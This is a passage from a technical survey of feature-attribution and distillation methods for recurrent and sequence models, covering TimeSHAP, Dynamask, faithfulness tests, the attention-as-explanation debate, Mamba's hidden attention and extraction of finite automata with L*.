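The last row means that the scores still varied a lot between runs, even after merging. An analyst who runs TimeSHAP once on a long history shouldn't trust small differences between events.

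On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the network's score and earlier events for 59%. In one history of 286 events, the latest payment contributed almost nothing (0.001 of a score of 0.84). The largest share, 0.48, came from a change of account settings four events earlier, which was followed by a login and then a payment. Fraud analysts know this sequence as typical of stolen accounts. The customer's age also had a high score, and a later audit found that the network wrongly flagged older customers more often. Scoring only the latest event would not have made either finding possible.

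Two features scored zero in every sequence because each had a constant value throughout the data, so replacing it with its average changed nothing. A zero like this can't show whether the network uses a feature. TimeSHAP explains one output per sequence, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to networks that make a prediction at every step, and explains each prediction using the steps up to that point.

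### Learned masks and segments

Instead of sampling subsets, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, search directly for a small set of values that is enough to preserve the prediction. Their method, Dynamask, gives each feature $i$ at each time $t$ a mask value $m_{t,i}$ between 0 and 1. One version blends the real value with $\mu_{t,i}$, the feature's average over neighbouring times:

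$$\tilde x_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

Dynamask adjusts the mask to keep the network's output close to the original while pushing all but a chosen fraction of the mask values to 0. An optional penalty reduces jumps in the mask values between neighbouring times. A user can look for the smallest fraction that still preserves the output to a given precision. Dynamask adjusts the mask using gradients through the network, so access to inputs and outputs alone isn't enough.

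Dynamask can mask a value by averaging it with those at neighbouring time steps. This works well for sudden events, such as a jump in blood pressure, because averaging smooths them away. It works less well for steady values. If blood pressure is dangerously high throughout the record, averaging leaves it unchanged, so Dynamask can assign it low importance.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on artificial data with three features, only one of which determined the label at any time. They trained a GRU on the data and compared the importance scores with the known rule. Dynamask reached 0.85 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, and integrated gradients came second with 0.79. Dynamask marked 32% of the values as important, close to the correct share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%. However, the test measures agreement with the rule behind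 the data, and the GRU may have learned a somewhat different rule.

A single time point rarely means much to a person, so later methods score segments. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for context, since the same spike in heart rate may be normal during exercise and alarming at rest. It first trains a separate network to recognise typical short patterns and to summarise the whole series. The summary adjusts how strongly each pattern counts in that series, and stretches that match a pattern strongly enough become segments. CoLaX then computes each segment's Shapley value from the original classifier's outputs, replacing removed segments with a straight line between their ends.

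In artificial data where identical patterns occurred in different contexts, CoLaX scored 0.933 on the same kind of measure, against 0.641 for ShapeX, an earlier segment method. Without the summary of the whole series, CoLaX scored 0.290. On real electrocardiograms, its lead over ShapeX was smaller (0.741 against 0.723), and ShapeX was better on separate measures of precision and recall. CoLaX can also miss important parts of the series outside its chosen segments, because it never removes them.

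In these tests, integrated gradients beat Dynamask on all four artificial data sets and on the electrocardiograms, reversing the earlier ranking of these two older methods. Zhang and colleagues used transformers and different data, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it shows that a single benchmark is a poor guide to which method to use.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods assume that a network's output on an input with missing or masked tokens reveals something about how it handles the original. But a network trained on real reviews has had no reason to learn a sensible response to "Pizza is but service is extremely slow", which nobody writes. A large change in the output may then reflect the strangeness of the gap more than the importance of the missing word. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu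 and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to Dynamask and similar methods. The objection also applies to TimeSHAP, which fills gaps with an average over events as different as logins and payments, and to the common practice of testing other importance methods by deleting the highest-scoring tokens.

The usual remedy for unrealistic masked inputs is to fill the gaps with plausible values. Zheng and colleagues train a generator to turn a masked series into one that resembles the training data, and give the classifier only the generated series. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, divide a heartbeat into the regions that cardiologists name, describe each region by features such as height and width, and generate a plausible replacement for whatever is missing. They argue that the choice of filler often dominates the explanation, and their results support this. On electrocardiograms,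 GRAIL's faithfulness score was 0.828 when the test also used generated replacements, but 0.374 when it used a neutral filler. On one set of artificial series, the scores were 0.872 and −0.184. The test with generated replacements favours GRAIL because it removes evidence in the same way GRAIL does.

Realistic replacements can make a word seem important even though the network ignores it. Suppose a network responds to "slow" and ignores "extremely", but "extremely" usually comes before complaints. If "slow" is missing and the generator fills the gap to suit the remaining words, it will choose a complaint more often when "extremely" is present. The output then falls, and the method attributes part of the drop to "extremely". Choosing the replacement independently of the other words avoids this, but brings back unnatural combinations. Menadjiev and colleagues choose the missing features independently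 by default, to isolate what the model uses, and offer replacements that fit the remaining features as an option. The same choice arises in Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define a missing feature's effect by averaging over values that fit the remaining ones, but assume that the features are independent to make the calculation practical.

Another option is to train the network with randomly masked inputs, so that its training data includes sequences with gaps. This works for someone still building the network, but a finished network has to be retrained, and the explanation then describes the retrained network instead of the original.

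### Language models behind an interface

A language model can supply its own realistic replacements. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response $r$ given the prompt $p$ with its average probability when the token at position $i$ is unknown:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v} P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ at } i)\; P(v \text{ at } i \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

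The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary and weights each by how well it fits the rest of the prompt, according to the model. The prompt never has a gap, and unnatural replacements get little weight. A positive score means that the actual token made the response more likely than other tokens would have on average, and a negative score means it made the response less likely.

Shilpika and colleagues used a negative score to improve a prompt. A small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a question introduced by the heading "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score. The model favoured a token from the word "Sentence" in its place. When the researchers changed the heading to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer.

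The method was tested on seven prompts and eight models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. On four tests of faithfulness, it was mostly better than or close to five other methods, including LIME and single-token removal. Seven prompts are too few to establish a general advantage. The method is also slow because each position requires a calculation for every token in the vocabulary, although including only likely tokens could speed it up. It also needs the model to give probabilities for text that the user supplies, which a chatbot doesn't do.

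Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, work from the model's text alone. Their method, ESCI, scores whole sentences of the prompt for their influence on a chosen sentence of the response. It collects prompts and responses from the language model and trains a surrogate on them, which gives a number called the energy to each pair. Real pairs should get a low energy and mismatched ones a high energy. Removing a prompt sentence $s_i$ and measuring the rise in energy would give a removal score without running the language model again:

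$$\Delta E_i = E(x \text{ without } s_i,\; y) - E(x, y)$$

ESCI speeds this up with a second network that learns to select prompt sentences in one step. This network is trained to make short selections that have low energy with the chosen response sentence, while the remaining sentences have high energy with it. The surrogate can also be retrained on the language model's answers to shortened prompts, so that its training data includes incomplete prompts.

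Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the language model, after which explaining a prompt takes no further queries. LIME needs up to 1,000 queries for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

To test it, Rezaee and colleagues had two models write short biographies from lists of facts. They then gave the model only the selected facts, and separately only the others, and measured how far each new text still implied the original sentence. The table shows the first result minus the second, so higher is better:

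| Selection by | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, using text output only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The language model itself, when asked | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Matching words between facts and response | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME was slightly better than ESCI on both models. ESCI beat the models' self-explanations only for Llama, though the paper's text doesn't limit the claim to Llama. Selecting more facts also helps on this measure, which probably explains part of why random choice did poorly, since it selected few. When Rezaee and colleagues measured similarity of wording and meaning instead, ESCI's score fell to 0.023 on both models, while LIME reached about 0.3 and simple word matching about 0.24.

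ESCI's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. Its surrogate learns which prompts and responses belong together, so it can rate a fact as important because it fits a sentence well, even if the language model would have written the same sentence without it. LIME is less prone to this error because it removes the fact and runs the language model again.

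## Tests of whether importance scores match the network

For the word "but" in the review "good but slow", the removal method gives a score of −0.416, cell differences give −0.429, and relevance propagation gives 0. All three calculations are correct, so checking the arithmetic can't show which score best describes the network. Asking readers which score seems right measures only plausibility. Researchers therefore compare the scores with the network's behaviour, most often by deleting the words a method ranks highest. They also test the methods on networks whose workings they already know.

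### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to its chosen label for the text $x$, and let $T$ be the few tokens with the highest scores. Two common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(T \text{ alone})$$

If the scores are faithful, deleting $T$ should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only $T$ should lower it very little. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a network gives the pizza review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and two methods each pick two words (the numbers are invented):

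| Words picked | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "but", "slow" | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| "service", "extremely" | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The first pair is better on both measures, but the measures can disagree. In a review where either "excellent" or "superb" is enough for the label, an explanation that contains only "superb" has a perfect sufficiency of 0. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, which looks like a complete failure.

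Many tests delete tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score, and record how fast the output falls. Deleting them in random order gives a baseline. Deleting tokens one at a time avoids having to choose the size of $T$, but the tests still rely on unnatural texts with gaps, and they favour importance methods that also work by deletion.

### Results that depend on how much of the input is kept

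A softer test, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, uses the scores as probabilities. Each token $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The test keeps the token with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces its vector with zeros. It then measures the distance $D$ between the model's next-token probabilities for the original text and for the masked one:

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, D_0 - D_{\text{kept}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{removed}}}{D_0}$$

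$D_0$ is the distance when every token is masked, $D_{\text{kept}}$ is the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to be kept, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the distance when they tend to be removed. Higher values are better for both measures, whereas lower values are better in the original version of sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. The expected number of kept tokens is the sum of the scores, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, which raises its soft sufficiency. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores had a higher soft sufficiency than six established methods, including integrated gradients. The random scores kept 80 words on average and reached 0.132, while the six methods kept between 8 and about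 20 words and reached 0.032 to 0.089.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method and text so that the average is a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. The first keeps 2.4 words on average and the second 1.56, although they rank the words identically. With a target of 0.39, the correction squares the first set and leaves the second unchanged, so both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

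After the correction, random scores came last for average sufficiency on both models tested, Llama and Mistral, but they still beat three of the eight methods on comprehensiveness on Llama. Huang and Chan note that most methods beat random scores only when the target is above about 0.5. They suggest that the models may need a lot of context to do the task at all, or that the methods may put the top words in the wrong order.

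The paper's own importance method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on Llama, at 0.919 against 0.887 for the next best. This lead comes from one data set of yes-or-no questions, where all the values are several times larger than on most of the others. Without it, Grad-ELLM averages about 0.55, slightly behind raw attention weights at about 0.57. The correction makes comparisons fairer, but an average over data sets may still not show which method is better on most of them.

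### Networks with a known answer

Deletion tests infer what a network relies on from how its output changes when parts of the input are deleted. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) avoided this inference by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so the right explanation was known before any test.

The first network decides whether a string has more a's than b's. One cell-state unit rises by a fixed amount at each "a" and falls by the same amount at each "b", so the letters should get scores of equal size and opposite sign. The second and third networks check whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with or without other letters in between. One counts letters, and the other simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. The fourth network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and predicts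 which closing bracket must come next, so the last unclosed bracket should score highest.

All four networks solve their tasks perfectly. Hao applied five methods to them, and only gradient times input and integrated gradients on the first network fully matched the expected scores. The failures had several causes:

- Plain gradients gave every letter a score of 0 on the counting task. Hao added up signed gradients, and those for "a" and "b" cancelled out. Squaring them first would avoid this, but would give both letters the same score.
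- When the counter returned to 0, relevance propagation had nothing to divide, and all earlier letters got 0. In "aabbb", only the last "b" received a score.
- In the bracket network, the values were so close to their limits that all three gradient-based methods gave 0 everywhere. Relevance propagation did find the right bracket.

Occlusion, which replaces one letter's vector with zeros, failed on the automaton network because a zero vector resets this network to its starting state. The network then behaves as if the string began after the masked letter. In "aacb", masking the first "a" leaves "acb", which still contains "ab" as a subsequence, so this "a" gets no score. Masking "c" leaves only "b", which changes the answer, so the irrelevant "c" gets a score. Occlusion correctly measures how the network responds to the masked string, but that response is weak evidence of how it processes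 the original.

Hao also ran a deletion test on the two networks that look for letter pairs. It removed the highest-scoring letter, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until the string contained none of the four pairs. The table gives the average percentage of each string that it had to remove, so lower is better:

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
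| Gradients | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

The two networks give the same answer for every string, but integrated gradients performs close to the best possible on one and no better than chance on the other. Someone who sees only a trained network's answers can't tell which kind it is. Hao pushed the gate values much closer to 0 and 1 than training usually does, so the failures may be milder in practice.

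### Arithmetic with trained networks

*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* reports a similar test on trained LSTMs. Each input sequence contains many numbers, two of which are marked as relevant by their position in the input vector. In one task the network has to add these two numbers, and in the other subtract the second from the first. Only subtraction requires the network to remember which number came first. For each task, the researchers trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit, and all of them learned the task almost perfectly.

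A faithful method should give all the importance to the two relevant numbers. In subtraction, the score of the second number should also fall as the number rises, for a correlation of −1. The last column shows a separate word-removal test on film reviews, in which 0 is the result for random removal and 100 is the result for removing the words that most change the label's probability:

| Method | Share on the two numbers, addition | Share, subtraction | Correlation with second number, subtraction | Word removal |
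|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% | −0.99 | 66 |
| Relevance propagation, gate gets nothing | 99.95% | 99.3% | −0.99 | 97 |
| Relevance propagation, gate gets half | 54.1% | 42.3% | −0.29 | −3 |
| Relevance propagation, proportional split | 18.1% | 15.0% | −0.08 | 15 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% | −0.50 | 92 |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% | −0.69 | 96 |

Only gradient times input and the first version of relevance propagation passed both arithmetic tasks. Occlusion probably failed at subtraction because the networks were trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers and responded unpredictably when one was missing. Contextual decomposition probably failed because its linear approximation becomes inaccurate when the gates are near their limits. Both methods still did very well in the word-removal test, so a good word-removal result doesn't guarantee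 a correct explanation, even in a network with one hidden unit.

These results are the best evidence for the rule that gives gates no relevance, though they don't show whether the rule scores a word like "but" correctly. Such a word changes how the network treats other words, much as the markers in the usual version of the addition task indicate which numbers to use. The researchers left those markers out because nobody knows how much importance a marker should get.

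To test explanations on real language, Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) used grammatical agreement, a test that *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* describes but doesn't repeat. A network predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should be the verb's subject. Deleting words gave worse explanations than replacing their vectors with zeros. The expected answer comes from grammar, so a faithful explanation could look wrong if the network relied on a different noun.

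### The right moment but the wrong feature

In a time series with several features, an importance method has to identify both which feature mattered and when. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested this on artificial series with 50 features and 50 time steps. They marked each class by raising or lowering the values in a known group of features and time steps. They then trained LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks, and reported results for those with over 95% accuracy.

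Most methods found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature at those steps as important. On a patient's record, for example, they might find the minute of a crisis but highlight every vital sign, even if only blood pressure had changed. With LSTMs, deleting the top-ranked values reduced accuracy about as much as deleting random values. Ismail and colleagues replaced the deleted values with new ones from the same background distribution, so unnatural gaps can't explain this result.

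When they rearranged the same data as an image for an ordinary convolutional network, or as a series with one feature, the scores became much more accurate. They therefore separate the two questions. They mask each time step in turn and measure how much the whole table of scores $R$ changes, then do the same for features at the steps that matter:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum \big|R(X) - R(X \text{ without step } t)\big|, \qquad \text{score}_{i,t} = \Delta_i^{\text{feature}} \times \Delta_t^{\text{time}}$$

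This method improved plain gradients on a convolutional network for time series. On a measure that combines precision and recall, they rose from 0.331 to 0.399 when the important cells were always in the same place, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when the cells moved. Both results are still far from a perfect 1, and the method has to recalculate the importance scores many times.

Ismail and colleagues also noticed that deletion results could be misleading. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked values lowered accuracy the most when deleted were the worst at finding the informative cells.

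### Results that depend on the predicted class

Baer, Grau and colleagues compared deletion tests against known answers more closely in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025). They hid one pattern, such as a wave or a pulse, at a random position in a noisy series of 150 steps. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height or length. Their networks were convolutional, not recurrent, but the deletion test is the same for both.

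Their deletion score is the average difference between the network's confidence after deleting the lowest-scoring values and its confidence after deleting the highest-scoring ones. By the known location of the pattern, explanations were better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of eight data sets. By the deletion score, they were better for the other class in six of the eight. In one network that had to tell tall waves from low ones, occlusion gave these results:

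| | Low wave | Tall wave |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the known location | 0.308 | 0.681 |
| Deletion score, replacing values with zero | 0.561 | 0.231 |

Across data sets and classes, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. One possible reason for the weak correlation is that a network has a default answer. If it chooses "tall" whenever the input looks unfamiliar, deleting the wave from a tall example may not change its answer, even if the explanation marked the wave correctly. Averaging over both classes would hide this effect.

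The pattern's known location can also be the wrong standard. When the pattern was a section where the level rose abruptly, the methods tended to mark only its edges. A network may need only the edges to measure the section's length, so these explanations could be faithful even though they overlap little with the known location.

The opposite problem arises when a network uses an input unrelated to the label. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus noise, and a second records only the same noise, which has no statistical connection to the label. A network that subtracts the second reading from the first to recover the signal depends on both sensors. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and relevance propagation all give importance to inputs like the second sensor, and so does a standard deletion test. The paper counts this as a fault.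 If the aim is to explain the network, though, the scores are right, and the mistake is to treat them as facts about the data.

A faithful explanation of one network may also fail to apply to another equally accurate network. *Signal or noise?* reports that when researchers retrained electrocardiogram networks from different random starting points, the networks' importance scores had an average correlation of only 0.52. Either the scores are noisy or the networks use different parts of the heartbeat. Either way, a doctor shouldn't treat one network's scores as a discovery about the heart.

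### What a complete score can't tell a user

So far, better methods could in principle fix the failures. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit that holds for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete: its scores add up to the change from the baseline output.
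- The method is linear, so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave differently near the input without changing the score. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise a patient's predicted risk, and tries to infer this from the score for blood pressure. The theorem considers the worst case over all the models that the user can't rule out. If sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when it isn't, then

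$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for each.

An example with a single input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One function is $f(x) = x$. A second function rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.75$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs differ from the baseline output by 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But a slightly higher input raises the first output and lowers the second. Integrated gradients and SHAP are linear and assign a score of zero to inputs that don't affect a function's output, so the same problem occurs in models that add up a separate function of each input.

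Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to other common uses of scores, such as finding features that a model shouldn't rely on and advising people how to get a different decision. The scores are still informative if the user knows that the model is nearly linear around the input, because that rules out the second function. The theorem also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete and directly give the effect of a very small change to the input. Complete scores can still divide the difference between the model's output and its baseline output among the features.

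Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. In the example, the user would raise the blood pressure a little and record the new prediction. This method requires no theory of importance, but the user has to know which question to ask.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that if one group of features is correlated, separate scores for each feature can't represent even some very simple functions, but scores for whole groups can. This supports scoring phrases such as "not good" as units.

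### Attention weights as importance scores

Some recurrent networks seem to come with importance scores already included. Instead of using only the last hidden state, they compute a weight for every hidden state and take the weighted average:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{a(h_t)}}{\sum_k e^{a(h_k)}}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta^\top \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Training determines the function $a$ and the output weights $\theta$. Each word has a positive attention weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1, so many researchers displayed them as explanations.

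Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show token importance in LSTMs that read the text in both directions. They compared attention weights with gradients, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across data sets and classes. Correlations between attention weights and the effects of removing single words were similarly low, while gradients and removal effects agreed better with each other.

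Replacing the LSTM with a network that processes each word separately raised the correlation between attention and gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that recurrence was the main cause of the weaker correlation. In an LSTM, $h_t$ already contains information from the words around position $t$, so a high attention weight on $h_t$ isn't necessarily a high weight on the word at that position.

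In their second set of experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found very different weights that favoured "was" and gave the same output of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that if such different weights lead to the same prediction, neither set can be presented as the reason for it.

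Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject this conclusion. A network computes its attention weights from its hidden states, using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one valid explanation among several.

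"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention by fixing all the weights to be equal. On two news data sets, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01, so changing the weights there can't show whether attention explains the predictions. On hospital records, used to predict diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper also compared eight networks trained from different random starting points. The attention weights stayed similar on short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, even though the training did not try to change them.

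In another test, they gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete LSTMs to make nearly the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible, and tested those weights in the same way. The table gives F1 scores:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
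|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the LSTM trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four data sets, while the alternative weights did much worse on three of them. On the anaemia data set, the alternative weights worked just as well, so Jain and Wallace's objection still applies there.

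Attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task, so they aren't arbitrary. But their usefulness to a second network doesn't show how much each word contributed to the first network's output, and the reply doesn't explain why the weights correlate only weakly with the effect of removing words. An attention map of a recurrent classifier is therefore a reasonable guide to which words to examine, but a poor basis for saying that one word caused the prediction.

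Later researchers tried to make attention more faithful, for instance by training it to select fewer words. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several such changes and cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone needs attention to measure importance when other methods exist. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), other studies found that whether attention is faithful depends heavily on the task. In Huang and Chan's corrected sufficiency test on Llama, attention from the last layer averaged 0.493, well above random scores (0.427) and close to the best method (0.505).

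### Hidden attention in Mamba

Mamba has no attention layer, but Ali, Zimerman and Wolf showed in 2024 that its update can be written in the same form. Expanding the state equation and multiplying by the output coefficient $C_t$ gives

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = C_t\, A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j$$

The values $\alpha_{t,j}$, which leave out the direct term $D_t x_t$, form a matrix that shows how strongly each earlier input affects each output of the layer. Unlike ordinary attention weights, they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

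The example is again the three-word review, with a state of one number, $B$ and $C$ equal to 1, and forget factors of 0.3 at "but" and 0.9 at "slow". At the last step, the hidden attention weights are 0.27 for "good", 0.9 for "but" and 1 for "slow". "But" has a high weight although it writes nothing to the state. Multiplying each weight by what the word writes gives 0.216, 0 and −0.9, the same remainders as in the additive method for LSTMs. Both methods give "but" no credit for reducing the weight of "good".

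The matrices also share the main weakness of attention in recurrent classifiers, because above the lowest layer a large weight at position $j$ may reflect an earlier word. They are also hard to inspect, because Mamba-1 has a separate matrix for every channel, or thousands per layer in the larger models. Averaging them gives a readable map, but opposite effects in different channels can cancel out.

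MambaLRP, the version of relevance propagation for Mamba, holds the coefficients constant, so it divides relevance within this part of a layer according to the same matrices. It then carries the relevance back through the gates and lower layers to the words. A map of the raw matrices shows how one layer combines its inputs but doesn't trace those inputs back to the text.

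## Distillation into finite automata

Importance scores, even correct ones, explain only how the network treats one text. Distillation can show how it would treat others, because the analyst studies a surrogate that imitates the network on many inputs. For a recurrent network, the obvious surrogate is a finite automaton, because both move from one state to the next with each symbol they read.

An automaton has a fixed list of states, one of which is the start state. Its transition rule $\delta$ gives the next state for every combination of current state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a string if it ends in one of them. Its update has the same form as that of a recurrent network:

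$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The difference is that $q_t$ comes from a short list, while $h_t$ can be any point in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

Parity, the task that Mamba-2 fails, needs an automaton with only two states. To accept strings with an even number of 1s, the automaton starts in the state "even", switches between "even" and "odd" at every 1, and stays where it is at every 0. These four transitions give the correct answer for strings of any length. A recurrent network that solves the task may have hundreds of hidden units, but it only has to distinguish the same two cases. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, cite a 1996 proof by Casey that a recurrent network which robustly learns a language that a finite automaton can recognise must organise its hidden states to match the automaton.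 Extracting the automaton in practice means finding its states among the network's hidden vectors.

### Dividing the hidden states into cells

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes and tests an early method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. The analyst cuts the range of every hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, which divides the space of hidden states into cells. Starting from the initial hidden state, the analyst feeds the network each possible symbol, records which cells the resulting states fall into, and repeats this from each new cell until no more appear. Every cell reached becomes a state of the automaton, and one sample hidden state from the cell determines that state's transitions and whether it accepts. A standard algorithm then merges states that give the same answer for every possible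 continuation.

Suppose a parity network has two hidden units, and the range of each is cut into two intervals, which makes four cells. The network starts in cell A and visits only two others, B and C. A and B accept, and C rejects. From either A or B, a 0 leads to B and a 1 leads to C. From C, a 0 leads back to C and a 1 leads to B. Because A and B both accept and have the same transitions, they can be merged, which leaves the two-state automaton for parity.

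This only works if no cell mixes hidden states that the network treats differently. If one cell contained both "even" and "odd" states, the sample would represent only one of them, and the recipe would not reveal the mistake. Finer cells reduce this risk, but dividing each of $d$ hidden units into $q$ intervals gives $q^d$ cells. With two intervals per unit, the 8 hidden units in the original paper give 256 cells, while 50 units give about $10^{15}$. Weiss and colleagues tried the recipe on networks of 50 or more units, and it did not complete an automaton within 1,000 seconds. The unfinished automata often had over 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

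A common alternative is to cluster the hidden states that the network reaches on real data, for instance with the k-means algorithm, which groups nearby points. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters in advance, and too few clusters again mix different states. (Tools such as DeepSeer and RNNRepair use clustered states for debugging.)

After clustering, Ginn and colleagues use a small classifier to split any cluster from which the same symbol leads to several different clusters. They applied this to inflecting words in real languages, such as turning "run" into "runs" for the third person singular. This task requires a transducer, an automaton that also writes output. On held-out Cebuano words, the extracted transducer got 86.5% right, the same as one written by an expert, but it had 280 states and the expert's had 30. On Tagalog, it got 38.3% right, compared with 77.8% for the expert's.

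These figures measure correct word forms, not agreement with the network. Ginn and colleagues wanted to build good transducers, so they used simple recurrent networks, because earlier researchers had found automata harder to extract from LSTMs and GRUs, and added a training penalty that encourages automaton-like behaviour. An analyst who has to explain a finished LSTM can't change its architecture or training.

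### Learning an automaton from the network's answers

Weiss and colleagues start from the network's outputs instead of its hidden states. They use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher. The teacher must be able to tell whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct, and must provide a counterexample if it is not. The trained network serves as the teacher. Labelling a string only requires running the network on it, but checking a whole automaton is much harder.

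Take a network trained to accept strings with an even number of 1s. L* keeps a table in which each row is a string and each column is an ending. The entry records whether the network accepts the string followed by the ending. The first row and the first column are both the empty string, $\varepsilon$. To find out where each symbol leads, L* also tests every row with a 0 or a 1 added:

| String | Network's answer | Status |
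|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | accept | state |
| 0 | accept | test, matches $\varepsilon$ |
| 1 | reject | test, matches nothing |

Since the row for "1" matches no existing state, L* makes it a state and tests its two extensions:

| String | Network's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | accept | state "even" |
| 1 | reject | state "odd" |
| 0 | accept | test, matches "even" |
| 10 | reject | test, matches "odd" |
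| 11 | accept | test, matches "even" |

Every test row now matches a state, so the table is closed and gives the arrows between states. A 0 leaves the automaton in its current state, and a 1 switches it between "even" and "odd". L* has found the two-state automaton after labelling only five strings.

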